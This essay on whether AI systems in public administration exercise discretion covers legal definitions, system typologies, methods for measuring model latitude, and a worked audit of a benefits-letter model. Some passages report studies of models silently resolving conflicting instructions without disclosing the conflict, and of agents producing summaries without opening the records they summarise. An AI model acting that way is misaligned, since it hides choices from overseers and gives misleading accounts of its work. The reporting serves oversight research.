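It can seem that a trained model only ever follows a rule and so never has discretion. Once developers have trained the letter reader and the benefits office has fixed its settings, it makes the same recommendation whenever it gets the same letter. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but operators can largely switch this off.) In principle, somebody could list every possible letter with the recommendation it would get. That list would be a rule, though it would be far too long to store.

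McCann (2023) concludes in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that an algorithm is never itself a site of discretion. An agency that relies on a deterministic algorithm has "fettered" its discretion, the legal term for binding itself in advance and so refusing to consider the case at hand. Adding randomness to the algorithm doesn't create discretion either, because officials may not decide on a whim.

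McCann is right about randomness, since adding a coin toss to the fee calculator would make it unpredictable without giving it any judgment. But determinism doesn't rule out discretion. Suppose a statute lets a judge sentence burglars to between one and five years. The judge gives a first offender with a sick child eighteen months, and would give the same sentence on any other day. Someone who knew the judge well enough could predict it. The judge still has discretion, because the statute would also have allowed two years.

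The statute governs the judge, whereas a perfect prediction of the judge's sentences only describes them. The enormous list of letters and recommendations is also only a description. Nobody enacted it or has read it, and the office could not cite it to the carer as the reason for collecting her debt of 1,800 euros.

A deterministic system can also be open to argument. Canadian courts judge a decision-maker's open-mindedness partly by asking whether any submission would be futile. The script that writes off every debt under a fixed sum would fail this test, because nothing in a claimant's letter can change the result. The model that reads the letters might change its recommendation if the claimant added a paragraph about her father's illness. McCann's stronger point is that people can refine their criteria while they decide, but training fixes the boundaries between a model's answers before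 the case arrives. That may be a good reason to distrust the model's decisions, but it doesn't show that the law has left the model nothing to decide.

### Four possible definitions

Under the first definition, a system has discretion if its written instructions permit more than one result. This applies the usual legal idea of an official's discretion to a system. Covilla finds the same core idea in Spanish, German, EU and American theories.

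Judging whether a learned model has discretion requires deciding which instructions count. A task-based test counts only the statute, while a system-based test also counts the office's policy, the program code and the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can't count as instructions merely because they determine the output. If they did, no trained model would have any latitude.

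On a behavioural definition, a system has discretion if its result can depend on features of the case that no stated rule mentions. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, describe how a teacher may waive a course's prerequisites for one student. Such decisions often involve extenuating circumstances that nobody could list in advance, and a system that responds to unlisted circumstances seems to do something similar. However, this definition also counts malfunctions as discretion. If a payment program rejects surnames with apostrophes, Mrs O'Brien's benefit depends on a feature that no rule mentions, but nobody would call that judgment.

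Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, focus on the difficulty of the task. They use "artificial discretion" for cases where AI augments or automates administrative discretion. In practice, they define discretion as carrying out tasks that require "nontrivial decisions". Issuing a parking ticket takes little discretion, intervening in a domestic dispute takes more, and designing a policy can take a great deal. They recommend automating tasks that take little discretion and using AI to support people where tasks are less structured, data are scarce or outcomes are hard to define. They say it is unclear how much discretion a task must involve before people do it better than AI.

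One of their examples of artificial discretion is software that reads the amounts on handwritten cheques. Bad handwriting can make this hard, but each cheque has only one right amount. Choosing which of two equally deserving children gets the last nursery place has no single right answer, even if an official could do it in a second. What counts as "nontrivial" also changes as machines improve, which is why the comparison with a machine in *Lola v. Skadden* was a poor test.

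The fourth definition treats choices that designers made before the case arrived as discretion. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how Dutch student grants came to be decided this way. Officials used to know many of the students and judged each one's situation. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could afford university. By the early 1980s, officers mostly accepted or rejected what a computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

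Bovens and Zouridis call the original arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. It became what they call a screen-level bureaucracy when staff began working through a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data and staff mainly maintain the software. The discretion moves to the designers, who decide what vague terms mean and how to connect different processes. For example, the designers of the student-grant system built in an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court did not accept.

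*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the shift had continued. Computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 percent of the country's 11 million yearly tax returns. In both systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the old software. Data analysts, who look for patterns such as signs of fraud, had also gained much latitude. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues) likewise found that data professionals in the Dutch police exercise discretion.

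These accounts fit learned models less well than hand-written programs. A programmer who writes "income below 1,500 euros" has chosen that limit. Someone who trains a fraud model chooses the data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, but usually nobody chooses other parts of how the model decides, such as how much a recent change of address should count.

Learned models can also apply kinds of law that earlier software couldn't easily handle. Bovens and Zouridis expected laws with an if/then structure to be much easier to automate than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. A language model can produce a recommendation under a hardship clause without anyone first translating the clause into if/then rules.

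### Applying the definitions to four systems

The first system is a hand-coded program that pays a heating allowance of 60 euros a month to every household with an income below 1,500 euros and a child under six.

The second is a bank's credit score, which adds up a few weighted facts:

- score = 200 + (20 × years in current job) + (2 × percentage of bills paid on time) − (50 × missed loan payments)

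The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 400. An applicant with three years in the same job, 90 percent of bills paid on time and one missed loan payment scores 200 + 60 + 180 − 50 = 390, so the bank refuses. Another six months in the job would have been enough.

The third system is a neural network, a learned model that passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. It takes 300 facts about a benefit claim and returns a fraud risk from 0 to 100. The office investigates every claim that scores above 80.

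The fourth is the letter reader, now with a two-page policy. Under the policy, it must write off debts below 100 euros. For larger debts, it must consider illness, caring duties and ability to repay, and recommend a write-off where repayment would cause serious hardship.

| System | Do the written instructions leave latitude? | Can features outside the stated rules change the result? | Is the decision nontrivial? | Did designers make choices that affect the result? |
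|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded allowance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Linear credit score | No, once the bank adopts the formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neural-network fraud score | Yes, unless estimating a fact doesn't count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with a two-page policy | Yes, for debts of 100 euros or more | Yes | Yes, for debts of 100 euros or more | Yes, at the office and at the supplier |

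The definitions disagree most about the credit score. Judging whether a stranger will repay a loan is nontrivial, but the formula settles every application, and a clerk could apply it by hand. The 50-point deduction for a missed payment came from data, not from a decision on principle. Still, the bank could read the formula and change any number it disliked, so it made the formula its own rule by adopting it.

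An office could claim to have adopted the neural network's numbers in the same way, but the claim would mean much less because nobody there could tell what they had agreed to. This is a difference of degree, since nobody could take in a linear formula with 5,000 terms either.

The fraud score also raises the dispute over whether finding facts involves discretion. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* holds that it doesn't. The paper takes the same view of questions that mix law and fact, such as whether an applicant is a "citizen" under a statute, because they too have only one correct answer. If this reasoning also covered "serious hardship", each debt would have one correct answer and the letter reader would have no discretion, so a discretion test would miss one of the clearest cases of judgment in the office. A legislature could avoid this by counting a result as permissible if a tribunal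 would uphold it. A tribunal would uphold either writing off the carer's debt or halving it, so the letter reader would have discretion in her case.

The designers made choices in all four systems. Even the programmer of the heating allowance had to decide whether "income" includes a tax refund. A test based on designers' choices would require oversight for every system, so it is a poor way to decide which ones need it. It is more useful for helping an auditor decide where to look.

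### Can the type of technology stand in for discretion?

A regulator might prefer to avoid these arguments and classify systems by how they work. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide them into five types:

- hand-coded systems, whose rules people write
- glass-box systems, which learn their rules from data but which experts can still inspect
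- black-box systems, whose learned logic even experts cannot meaningfully inspect
- general-purpose systems, such as language models, which developers train broadly and others adapt to many tasks
- agentic systems, which pursue goals and act on their surroundings over time.

Four diagnostic questions are enough to classify a system. The heating allowance system is hand-coded, the credit scoring model is a glass box, the fraud scoring model is a black box, and the letter reader is general-purpose. A law could require oversight for every system except hand-coded ones, much as Finland lets only systems with human-written rules make decisions alone.

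However, Rystrøm and colleagues designed the typology to separate systems with different effects on public values such as transparency and accountability, and it is a poor guide to discretion. One of their glass-box examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can see how much each factor counts, but deciding what to do about a family at risk still takes a great deal of judgment.

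A general-purpose system can also do work that leaves no latitude. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which was illegal. The law allowed only one correct answer, so this was a plain error. In the benefits office, the same language model could copy dates of birth from scanned forms and then judge hardship letters, and it would have more latitude in the second task even though its technical type hadn't changed.

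A system's type is more useful for determining what evidence an inspector can get. An inspector can read the code of a hand-coded system and the learned weights of a glass box, but has to study a black box mainly by testing its behaviour. With a general-purpose system, the supplier may also hold much of the relevant information.

Even a complete technical description of an AI system can leave out who decides what. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the Canadian government's first AI register and found that the register describes them mainly in technical terms and obscures the human discretion needed to operate them.

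### Does discretion require understanding?

Some writers would object that a model cannot exercise discretion because it doesn't understand reasons. McCann describes discretion in public law as both a power to choose and a duty to decide through personal judgment, in good faith and with attention to the relevant factors. Canadian law calls a decision discretionary even when only one outcome would be reasonable, and it still sets expectations for how the official reaches that outcome. An algorithm can't act in bad faith, but McCann argues that this doesn't mean it acts in good faith. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* similarly treats discretion as giving reasons and being accountable for them, and warns that tools built on statistical regularities can mishandle unusual cases.

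On the other side, Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in public administration often resemble street-level officials, and often act like indifferent ones. The comparison helps because indifferent officials still have discretion. If a bored caseworker refuses every letter after four o'clock without considering the reasons in it, the law treats this as a misuse of discretion. Vredenburgh worries that such systems could give a whole agency the same moral disposition.

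Experiments show that models can at least respond to legal considerations. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy did not. Sympathy had somewhat influenced the human judges, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by Eric Posner. In another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and correctly.

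These results don't settle whether the models understood anything. Posner said in the lecture that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what motivates its decision. The experiments also tested cases where the law supplied rules or precedents to follow, so they are weaker evidence of what a model does when the law leaves the answer open.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "exercising discretion". It can mean having the power to settle what the rules leave open, or using that power in the reasoned way the law expects. If the letter reader decides cases alone, it has that power whether or not it understands the letters.

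A carelessly worded statute could confuse the power to settle what the rules leave open with the ability to judge properly. Suppose it required oversight whenever "a system exercises discretion", and a court then accepted McCann's view that algorithms never do. No system would need oversight, because the court had found that none of them could judge properly. McCann wants the opposite result, arguing that where the law calls for discretion, the people and institutions around the algorithm must preserve it. The statute could avoid this problem by defining discretion as the power alone. The dispute over whether models understand would then affect what kind of oversight the law requires. If models cannot weigh reasons, for example, a yearly audit of the letter reader would not be enough, and a caseworker would have to judge the letters.

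### Which definition could the law use?

The easiest definition to apply is that discretion is the latitude the written instructions leave. An inspector would collect the statute, the office's policy, the prompt and any decision rules that people have written or adopted in a form they can read. The inspector would then ask whether a competent clerk with these documents and the facts of a case could reach more than one permissible result. If so, and the system picks the result, it exercises discretion. The clerk would get 390 for the loan applicant every time, but the documents don't settle what to do about the carer's debt.

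The inspector could do this before the office used the system, without understanding its weights or deciding whether it has a mind. Courts and labour boards already ask a similar question about nurses and lawyers. Hart showed that nearly every rule has some doubtful cases, so the law would also have to say how much latitude is enough.

A drawback of this definition is that it depends on the written rules for a model rather than on what the model does. Suppose the letter reader refuses to write off an 80-euro debt because the claimant's letter was rude. The policy leaves no latitude for debts below 100 euros, so the test would require no oversight of these cases, and the office would need quality checks to find the error. The test would also miss a bad choice by the programmer of the heating allowance, because once the code counts a tax refund as income, the clerk can reach only one result.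 If the test counted only the statute, it could catch that choice, but it would also disregard the limits set by the bank's formula.

An office could also change the paperwork without changing the model's behaviour. It might replace the two-page policy with forty pages that specify how many years of repayment count as serious hardship and how much to deduct for a sick relative. A clerk following the new policy would reach one answer in almost every case, so the inspector would no longer require oversight, even if the letter reader ignored most of the policy and made the same recommendations as before.

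## How can discretion in a learned model be measured?

A model's written instructions show how much latitude it has, but learning how it uses that latitude requires running it on cases and counting its responses. Computer scientists and lawyers have tried several ways of counting, most of which don't separate discretion from other things.

### Which principle wins?

One method comes from research on chatbot training. Developers show an annotator, either a person or a model, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Buyl and colleagues argue that annotators have discretion much as judges do, and measure it by comparing each choice with a list of principles.

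For each pair of answers, they ask of every principle separately whether it favours one answer, the other or neither. The pair then belongs to one of three groups:

- consensus, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other
- conflict, where at least two principles favour different answers
- indifference, where no principle favours either answer.

Suppose the principles are to be helpful, to avoid harm and to refer people to experts. If the two answers are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor", helpfulness favours the aspirin and referral favours the doctor, so the principles conflict and the annotator has to decide which takes priority. The annotator has nothing to decide under consensus, when the principles agree on an answer, but can still choose under indifference, when no principle favours either answer and so none explains the choice.

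Three measures follow. All of them leave out pairs on which the annotator had no preference.

- arbitrariness = consensus pairs where the annotator chose the answer the principles disfavour ÷ all consensus pairs
- supremacy of principle A over principle B = pairs where A and B disagree and the annotator sided with A ÷ all pairs where A and B disagree
- discrepancy = pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders ÷ all pairs of principles

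If the principles of avoiding harm and being helpful favor different answers in 200 pairs, and an annotator picks the safer answer in 150 of them, avoiding harm has a supremacy of 75 percent over being helpful.

To turn these percentages into a ranking, the researchers give each principle a weight, similar to a chess rating. They assume that the chance of principle A prevailing over principle B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(weight of A − weight of B)), and choose the weights that best predict the annotator's choices. A has a 50 percent chance if the weights are equal and a 73 percent chance if its weight is 1 higher. Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order. For example, if one ranks three principles A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they disagree about one pair in three, so their discrepancy is 33 percent.

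The researchers applied the measures to two public collections of human choices, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither came with a full list of principles, so the researchers took 21 from the Collective Constitutional AI project, including "reject cruelty", "be helpful" and "respect human rights". They used GPT-4o to label which answer each principle favoured.

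The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where they agreed, human labellers still chose the answer the principles disfavoured 28.9 percent of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4 percent in the Peking data. The models varied greatly, and all of them have since been replaced by newer ones.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, Peking data | Discrepancy with humans, Anthropic data | Discrepancy with humans, Peking data |
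|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before preference training | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after preference training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after preference training | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
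| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward model ranked the principles much as people did, but Llama-3, which was trained with reward models of this kind, did not. Its ranking was about as far from the human one after training as before. If the same happened at the benefits office, a supplier could truthfully say it had trained the letter reader on caseworkers' choices, and the letter reader could still weigh illness against ability to repay quite differently from any caseworker.

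GPT-4o's arbitrariness score means very little because GPT-4o also judged what the principles favoured, so it could only score badly by contradicting its own judgements. This may also have made other labellers' scores worse, since a labeller who understood a principle better than GPT-4o did would count as arbitrary.

"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for what the human labellers did, because they weren't given the 21 principles. The researchers chose those afterwards, and Anthropic has said that it largely let its labellers use their own intuitions about what was harmful. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, a 2026 paper that draws on theories of interpretation, suggests that such departures from a consensus are cases of misreading or ignoring the text, but these labellers had not been given the text. The 28.9 percent therefore includes an unknown number of reasonable choices that the borrowed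 list didn't anticipate.

The list of principles also affects how much discretion the method finds. Adding a principle can turn a consensus into a conflict, but it can't remove a conflict, because the two principles that disagreed still disagree. An office that added "be fair to people who have repaid" to its policy would raise its measured discretion without changing any decision. More specific principles reduce conflict, but may leave more pairs that no principle covers.

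Discrepancy also needs a baseline. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs to rank, so GPT-4o's discrepancy of 35.1 percent on the Anthropic data means that it ordered about 74 pairs differently from the human labellers. The Peking data offers a baseline because its labellers also judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking implied by their helpfulness choices differed by 25.6 percent from the one implied by their general preferences. On that data, Claude and GPT-4o differed from the human labellers by no more than this.

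*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared newer models' recommendations in everyday dilemmas with people's preferences. The gaps were large where people disagreed, because the models' answers varied much less than people's. Models from ten families also tended to agree with each other. If the same held for hardship letters, caseworkers might split evenly on a type of debt while almost any model the office could buy would take the same side.

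*Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of conflicting instructions with no rule about which took priority. The models acknowledged the conflict when asked directly, but when doing the task they often followed one instruction without mentioning the conflict. Even answers that looked like compromises could favor one instruction. A caseworker who read the letter reader's recommendation might therefore see no sign that the model had chosen between instructions. An auditor has to look for conflicts in the instructions rather than wait for the model to report them.

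### Equally accurate models that disagree

Another way to measure discretion, which requires no principles, is to compare models that are about equally accurate overall. Developers can usually train many such models that decide some people's cases differently, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. When these models disagree about a claimant, the decision depends on which one the office happened to choose.

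Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed a measure called ambiguity:

- ambiguity = people whose decision would change under at least one competing model ÷ all people

A model counts as competing if its accuracy is within a small margin of the office's own model, such as one percentage point.

Suppose the benefits office tests three fraud models on ten old claims whose true outcomes it knows. Model A, which the office uses, gets only claim 1 wrong, model B only claim 2, and model C only claim 3, so all three are 90 percent accurate. Switching from A to B would change the decisions on claims 1 and 2, and switching from A to C would change those on claims 1 and 3. The decisions on three of the ten claims could therefore change, so the ambiguity is 30 percent, although each switch would change only two.

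Marx and colleagues studied models that predict whether American defendants will reoffend. Among models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, they found an ambiguity of 44 percent, meaning that the choice of model could change the prediction for 44 percent of defendants. Switching to a single competing model could change 17 percent of the predictions. In related data on violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9 percent of African-American defendants but only 37.2 percent of white defendants. An accuracy test could not have revealed this, because the models were about equally accurate.

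An office can estimate ambiguity by retraining its model many times with small variations, keeping the versions that perform almost as well as the original, and counting how many decisions change. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if a system declined to decide whenever competing models disagreed, ambiguity would be the share of cases it declined. In the example, the office would send three claims in ten to an investigator. Unlike the model's own confidence estimate, this method can flag a case where the model is confident but wrong, provided that some equally good model gets it right.

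Disagreement between models shows that the data and the accuracy target don't settle a person's case, but the law may still settle it. Each claimant, for example, either committed fraud or didn't. Two equally accurate programs that read dates of birth from scanned forms could misread different handwriting, and their ambiguity would have nothing to do with discretion. Nor does agreement between models show that discretion is absent. If every supplier trained its model on the senior panel's old decisions, all of the models might recommend collecting the carer's 1,800 euros, even though a tribunal would also uphold a write-off.

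Ambiguity is more informative about discretion when the law is already known to leave the question open. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, the legal-technology product manager Rizner draws on an empirical study, written with Matthew Krzus, of how language models differ on breach of contract and its remedies. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to perform or pay, so a lawyer could defend either answer. Rizner concludes that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgment, which seems right wherever two models would answer such a question differently. The person who approves the purchase would be making that judgment, probably without knowing it.

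### Comparing models with judges

Legal scholars have instead given models the same cases as human judges and tested which factors change their decisions. In the war-crimes appeal described earlier, precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Posner and Saran also compared GPT-4o with law students and found that it behaved like the students, even when prompted to decide as a federal judge would.

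Klerman and Spamann's second experiment, in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), bears directly on discretion because it varied whether the law was a rule or a standard. They designed it for 61 American federal judges, who had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that amount at $250,000, and Nebraska law would not.

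The experimenters varied three things:

1. The court sat either in Wyoming, which has a rule, or in South Dakota, which has a standard. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both friends lived.
2. The accident happened either in Kansas, with both friends living in Nebraska, or the other way round.
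3. Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic person. One version might have a paramedic and another a drug dealer.

This made eight versions of the case. Each judge got one version, with the briefs and the legal sources, and had 50 minutes to decide.

The judges reached the correct result, as the experimenters defined it, 52 percent of the time. They had only two states to choose from, so random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both reached the correct result every time. Only older models did slightly worse than the judges. Sympathy affected neither the judges nor GPT-5.

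The experiment can't easily distinguish discretion from error, so it doesn't clearly show that judges use discretion and models don't. A South Dakota judge who applied the law of the accident state may have misunderstood the standard, or may have decided that the place of the accident was the most significant connection. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of the "errors" may be discretion. They also point out that the experiment can't isolate the effect of having a standard, because the two states' laws also differ in substance, with one based on the place of the accident and the other on the home. According to the original researchers' summary, in a blog post by Lutzi (2023), judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as if they had the rule.

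The Wyoming results are harder to attribute to discretion, because the rule there leaves judges almost none. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did.

The result shows that GPT-5 applies settled law reliably, but not how it chooses when both answers are permissible. It also shows that GPT-5 treats a loosely worded standard much like a rule. An office that wrote "serious hardship" into its policy, hoping to have each family considered separately, might instead get one fixed interpretation.

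Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing discretion, because its cases set the legal rule against what seems just in the circumstances. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference.

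If that also holds for hardship letters, one line in the prompt matters more than anything a claimant writes. An administrator who changed "apply the policy" to "do what is fair" could quickly reverse thousands of recommendations. Whoever writes the prompt would then hold most of the discretion. However, these models were not the strongest of their time, and newer ones may balance considerations better.

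A model can score well on criminal sentencing without exercising judgment. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, since nobody knows the correct one. It found that every model it tested was closer to the average than the judges were, and suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately. But suppose five judges give a burglar two, three, four, five and six years. The average is four years, and the judges differ from it by 1.2 years on average. A machine that always answered "five years" would differ from it by only one year, so it would score better than the judges while ignoring the facts of the case.

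### The same question in other words

Researchers have tested whether a model's answer to a legal question changes when they reword the question but keep its substance. A model that did this would be similar to a judge whose decision depended on the font of the brief, who would be using discretion badly, if at all.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) systematically varied its questions about the meaning of legal terms, without trying to trick the models, and still found their answers unstable. It notes that Choi had reached a similar conclusion by having Claude 3.5 paraphrase each scenario. Models can even give different answers to identically worded questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose study Posner and Saran summarise, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decide which party should win a series of invented disputes. Some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions, even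 with the randomness setting at zero.

Models also change over time. Carissa Chen put 100 questions of historical legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, Chen found that the same commercial model might answer the same question differently a few months later. An office that measures its letter-reading model in March can't assume the measurements still hold in September, unless the supplier has frozen the model.

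These findings seem to contradict GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident case, which held up when Posner and Saran changed the prompts. The results probably differ partly because newer models are steadier. The questions also differ, since a careful reader could find the answer to the car accident case in the materials, whereas the interpretation studies often use doubtful cases, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable. Wording can affect the result more when the law doesn't determine it, so the office would learn little about either kind of question from a test that mixed them.

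### An audit of 1,000 letters

The benefits office could avoid that mixture by sorting its cases before it scores them. Suppose it draws 1,000 old hardship letters at random and hires three experienced caseworkers from another office to read them. They get the two-page policy and the facts, but not the model's recommendations. For each letter, they record whether a tribunal would uphold only one recommendation or more than one. They mark 700 letters as settled, write down the recommendation for each, and mark the other 300 as open.

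The office then runs the letter reader on all 1,000. In the settled group, any answer that differs from the readers' is an error. If the letter reader refuses to write off an 80-euro debt because the claimant was rude, this part of the audit will catch it.

The open letters have no answer key, so the office edits them and watches whether the recommendation changes. It makes three comparisons:

1. It changes a fact that the policy tells the model to consider. The carer's letter might say that she can spare 60 euros a month instead of 20, which would cut the time to repay from seven and a half years to two and a half.
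2. It changes only the wording. The carer's letter gives the same facts in a different order, without the apology in the first line.
3. It submits the original letter again, to find out how often the recommendation changes for no reason at all.

The table gives invented results for two letter readers from different suppliers and for the script that writes off every debt under a fixed sum.

| System | Errors in 700 settled letters | Changes after a relevant fact changed, 300 open letters | Changes after only the wording changed | Changes on resubmission |
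|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reader A | 21 (3%) | 120 (40%) | 15 (5%) | 6 (2%) |
| Letter reader B | 21 (3%) | 36 (12%) | 90 (30%) | 6 (2%) |
| Fixed-sum script | 140 (20%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B make equally few errors. If each also matched the senior panel on 210 of the open letters, both would score 88.9 percent on an ordinary accuracy test. Yet A mostly responds to claimants' circumstances, while B responds more to how they write. Claimants who can't write a good letter would do worse with B, and its accuracy score wouldn't show this.

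The 40 percent shouldn't be read as a score out of 100, because a new fact need not change the result. Having 60 euros to spare instead of 20 makes a write-off less pressing, but the right recommendation may stay the same, and a model that changed its recommendation at every new fact would be unreliable. The direction of a change is easier to assess. If A recommended collecting the debt when the carer had 20 euros to spare and writing it off when she had 60, any caseworker could recognise the mistake, even though a tribunal might have upheld either recommendation alone. The office should count such reversals as errors too.

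The supremacy measure can show how a model uses its discretion. Suppose that in 100 of the open letters, caring duties favour a write-off and ability to repay favours collection. If A chooses a write-off in 80 of them, and the office's own staff did so in 55, adopting A would make the office more generous to carers. Neither figure is an error rate, but comparing them would show the office that it was about to change its policy. It could then ask whoever has the authority to make that change.

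The audit also helps separate the task-based test from the system-based one. The 300 open letters describe the task, since they would still be open if the office used the script, a caseworker or nothing at all. A legislature could therefore set the threshold for a task-based test as a share of open letters, perhaps one in ten. The edits show how each system behaves. The script never responds to a claimant's circumstances, because its programmer settled every case in advance. Both letter readers choose among permissible results in the open cases, so B exercises discretion as much as A does. A system-based test would require oversight of both, and the edits would suggest that B should not be reading letters at all.

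Running the model is cheap, and most of the expense is the readers' time. If three people each sort the same 1,000 letters at ten minutes a letter, they would spend 500 hours in total. That is a lot for a small office but not for a national agency that might otherwise pay caseworkers to review every recommendation.

### Where the readers' judgment enters

The readers have to use judgment to say where judgment is needed. Hart's toy car shows why they will sometimes disagree, so the office needs a rule for letters on which they do. Suppose it counted a letter as open if any one of the three readers thought so. If it required two of the three instead, 80 more letters might count as settled. If A went against the majority's answer in 20 of those, its error rate would rise from 3 percent (21 of 700) to 5.3 percent (41 of 780), although A had done nothing differently. The office should publish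 the results under both rules and report how often the readers disagreed.

Readers with similar backgrounds cause a less visible problem. Three members of the senior panel might all think it obvious that a claimant who ignored two reminders should repay, and mark the carer's letter as settled. The audit would then count a permissible write-off as an error, and the office might retrain the model to be as strict as the panel. Including readers from outside the office reduces this risk, and the office can use past tribunal decisions to check whether readers mark too many letters as settled. Using a language model as a reader to save money would repeat the problem with GPT-4o's score, especially if the same supplier provided both the reader and the system being checked.

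The readers also decide which edits are relevant. Wording can be relevant, because a confused letter with half its sentences missing may come from someone too ill to write a better one. Tidying it up for the wording test would remove evidence that a good caseworker would notice. Readers should approve each edit before anyone runs the model, because afterwards it would be tempting to call any edit that changed the recommendation relevant. They also need to check that an edited letter is still open. If the carer had 900 euros a month to spare, hardly any tribunal would uphold a full write-off, and the letter would belong with the settled ones.

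Although the audit relies on this judgment, it would expose the office that replaced its two-page policy with a forty-page one to escape a discretion test. Under the longer policy, the readers might mark 960 letters as settled and only 40 as open, leaving almost no latitude on paper. But they would also have answers for 260 letters that previously had none. If the model ignored the new pages and went against them in 100 of those letters, its errors would rise from 21 in 700 to 121 in 960, or 12.6 percent. The office could then change the model until it followed the longer policy, or admit that the model was still exercising discretion that the policy no longer allowed.

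## Do AI agents exercise discretion even in routine tasks?

An inspector can look for discretion in a learned model by asking whether a clerk with the written instructions and the facts could reach more than one permissible result. In this test, someone has already collected the facts. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses and uses tools along the way, often has to collect them itself.

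Suppose a town renews parking permits for anyone who lives in the zone and has no unpaid parking fines. Nobody at the town hall has any say in who qualifies. The town gives the work to an agent, a language model that can search the population register, the vehicle register and the fines database, and send emails. The town instructs it to process the day's renewals.

One applicant is a nurse who moved into the zone in March. The population register has her new address, but the vehicle register still has her mother's, on the other side of town. The agent might

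- open the vehicle register first, find an address outside the zone and refuse
- open both registers, trust the more recent entry and renew
- email the nurse and wait. She is working nights and replies on Monday, but her permit ran out on Friday and she got a 40-euro fine on Saturday.

The nurse does live in the zone, so the rule allows only one result. But the agent still has to decide which records to search, which address to believe, whom to contact and when to stop. This is path discretion, which is latitude over the steps towards a result rather than over the result itself.

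Clerks, like AI agents, have always had path discretion. The old definition of a ministerial duty didn't cover it, because the definition applied only once the facts were "admitted or proved". An agent can choose a different order of checks for each applicant, whereas a hand-coded program has no path discretion because its programmer has fixed the order for everyone.

Permit renewals can require discretion even when they have clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition, the features that *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) lists as making public-sector tasks suitable for automation. An agent with all three would still have to decide what to do about the nurse's two addresses.

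### What agents read before they answer

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested ten language models in four simulated public services, including a city's budget round and a hospital's staffing plan. When told to write a short summary of the files in a directory, the agents produced something in 86 percent of runs but opened the main records in only half. With open instructions such as "Do what you want", they read the records in nearly all runs but produced something in fewer than one in five.

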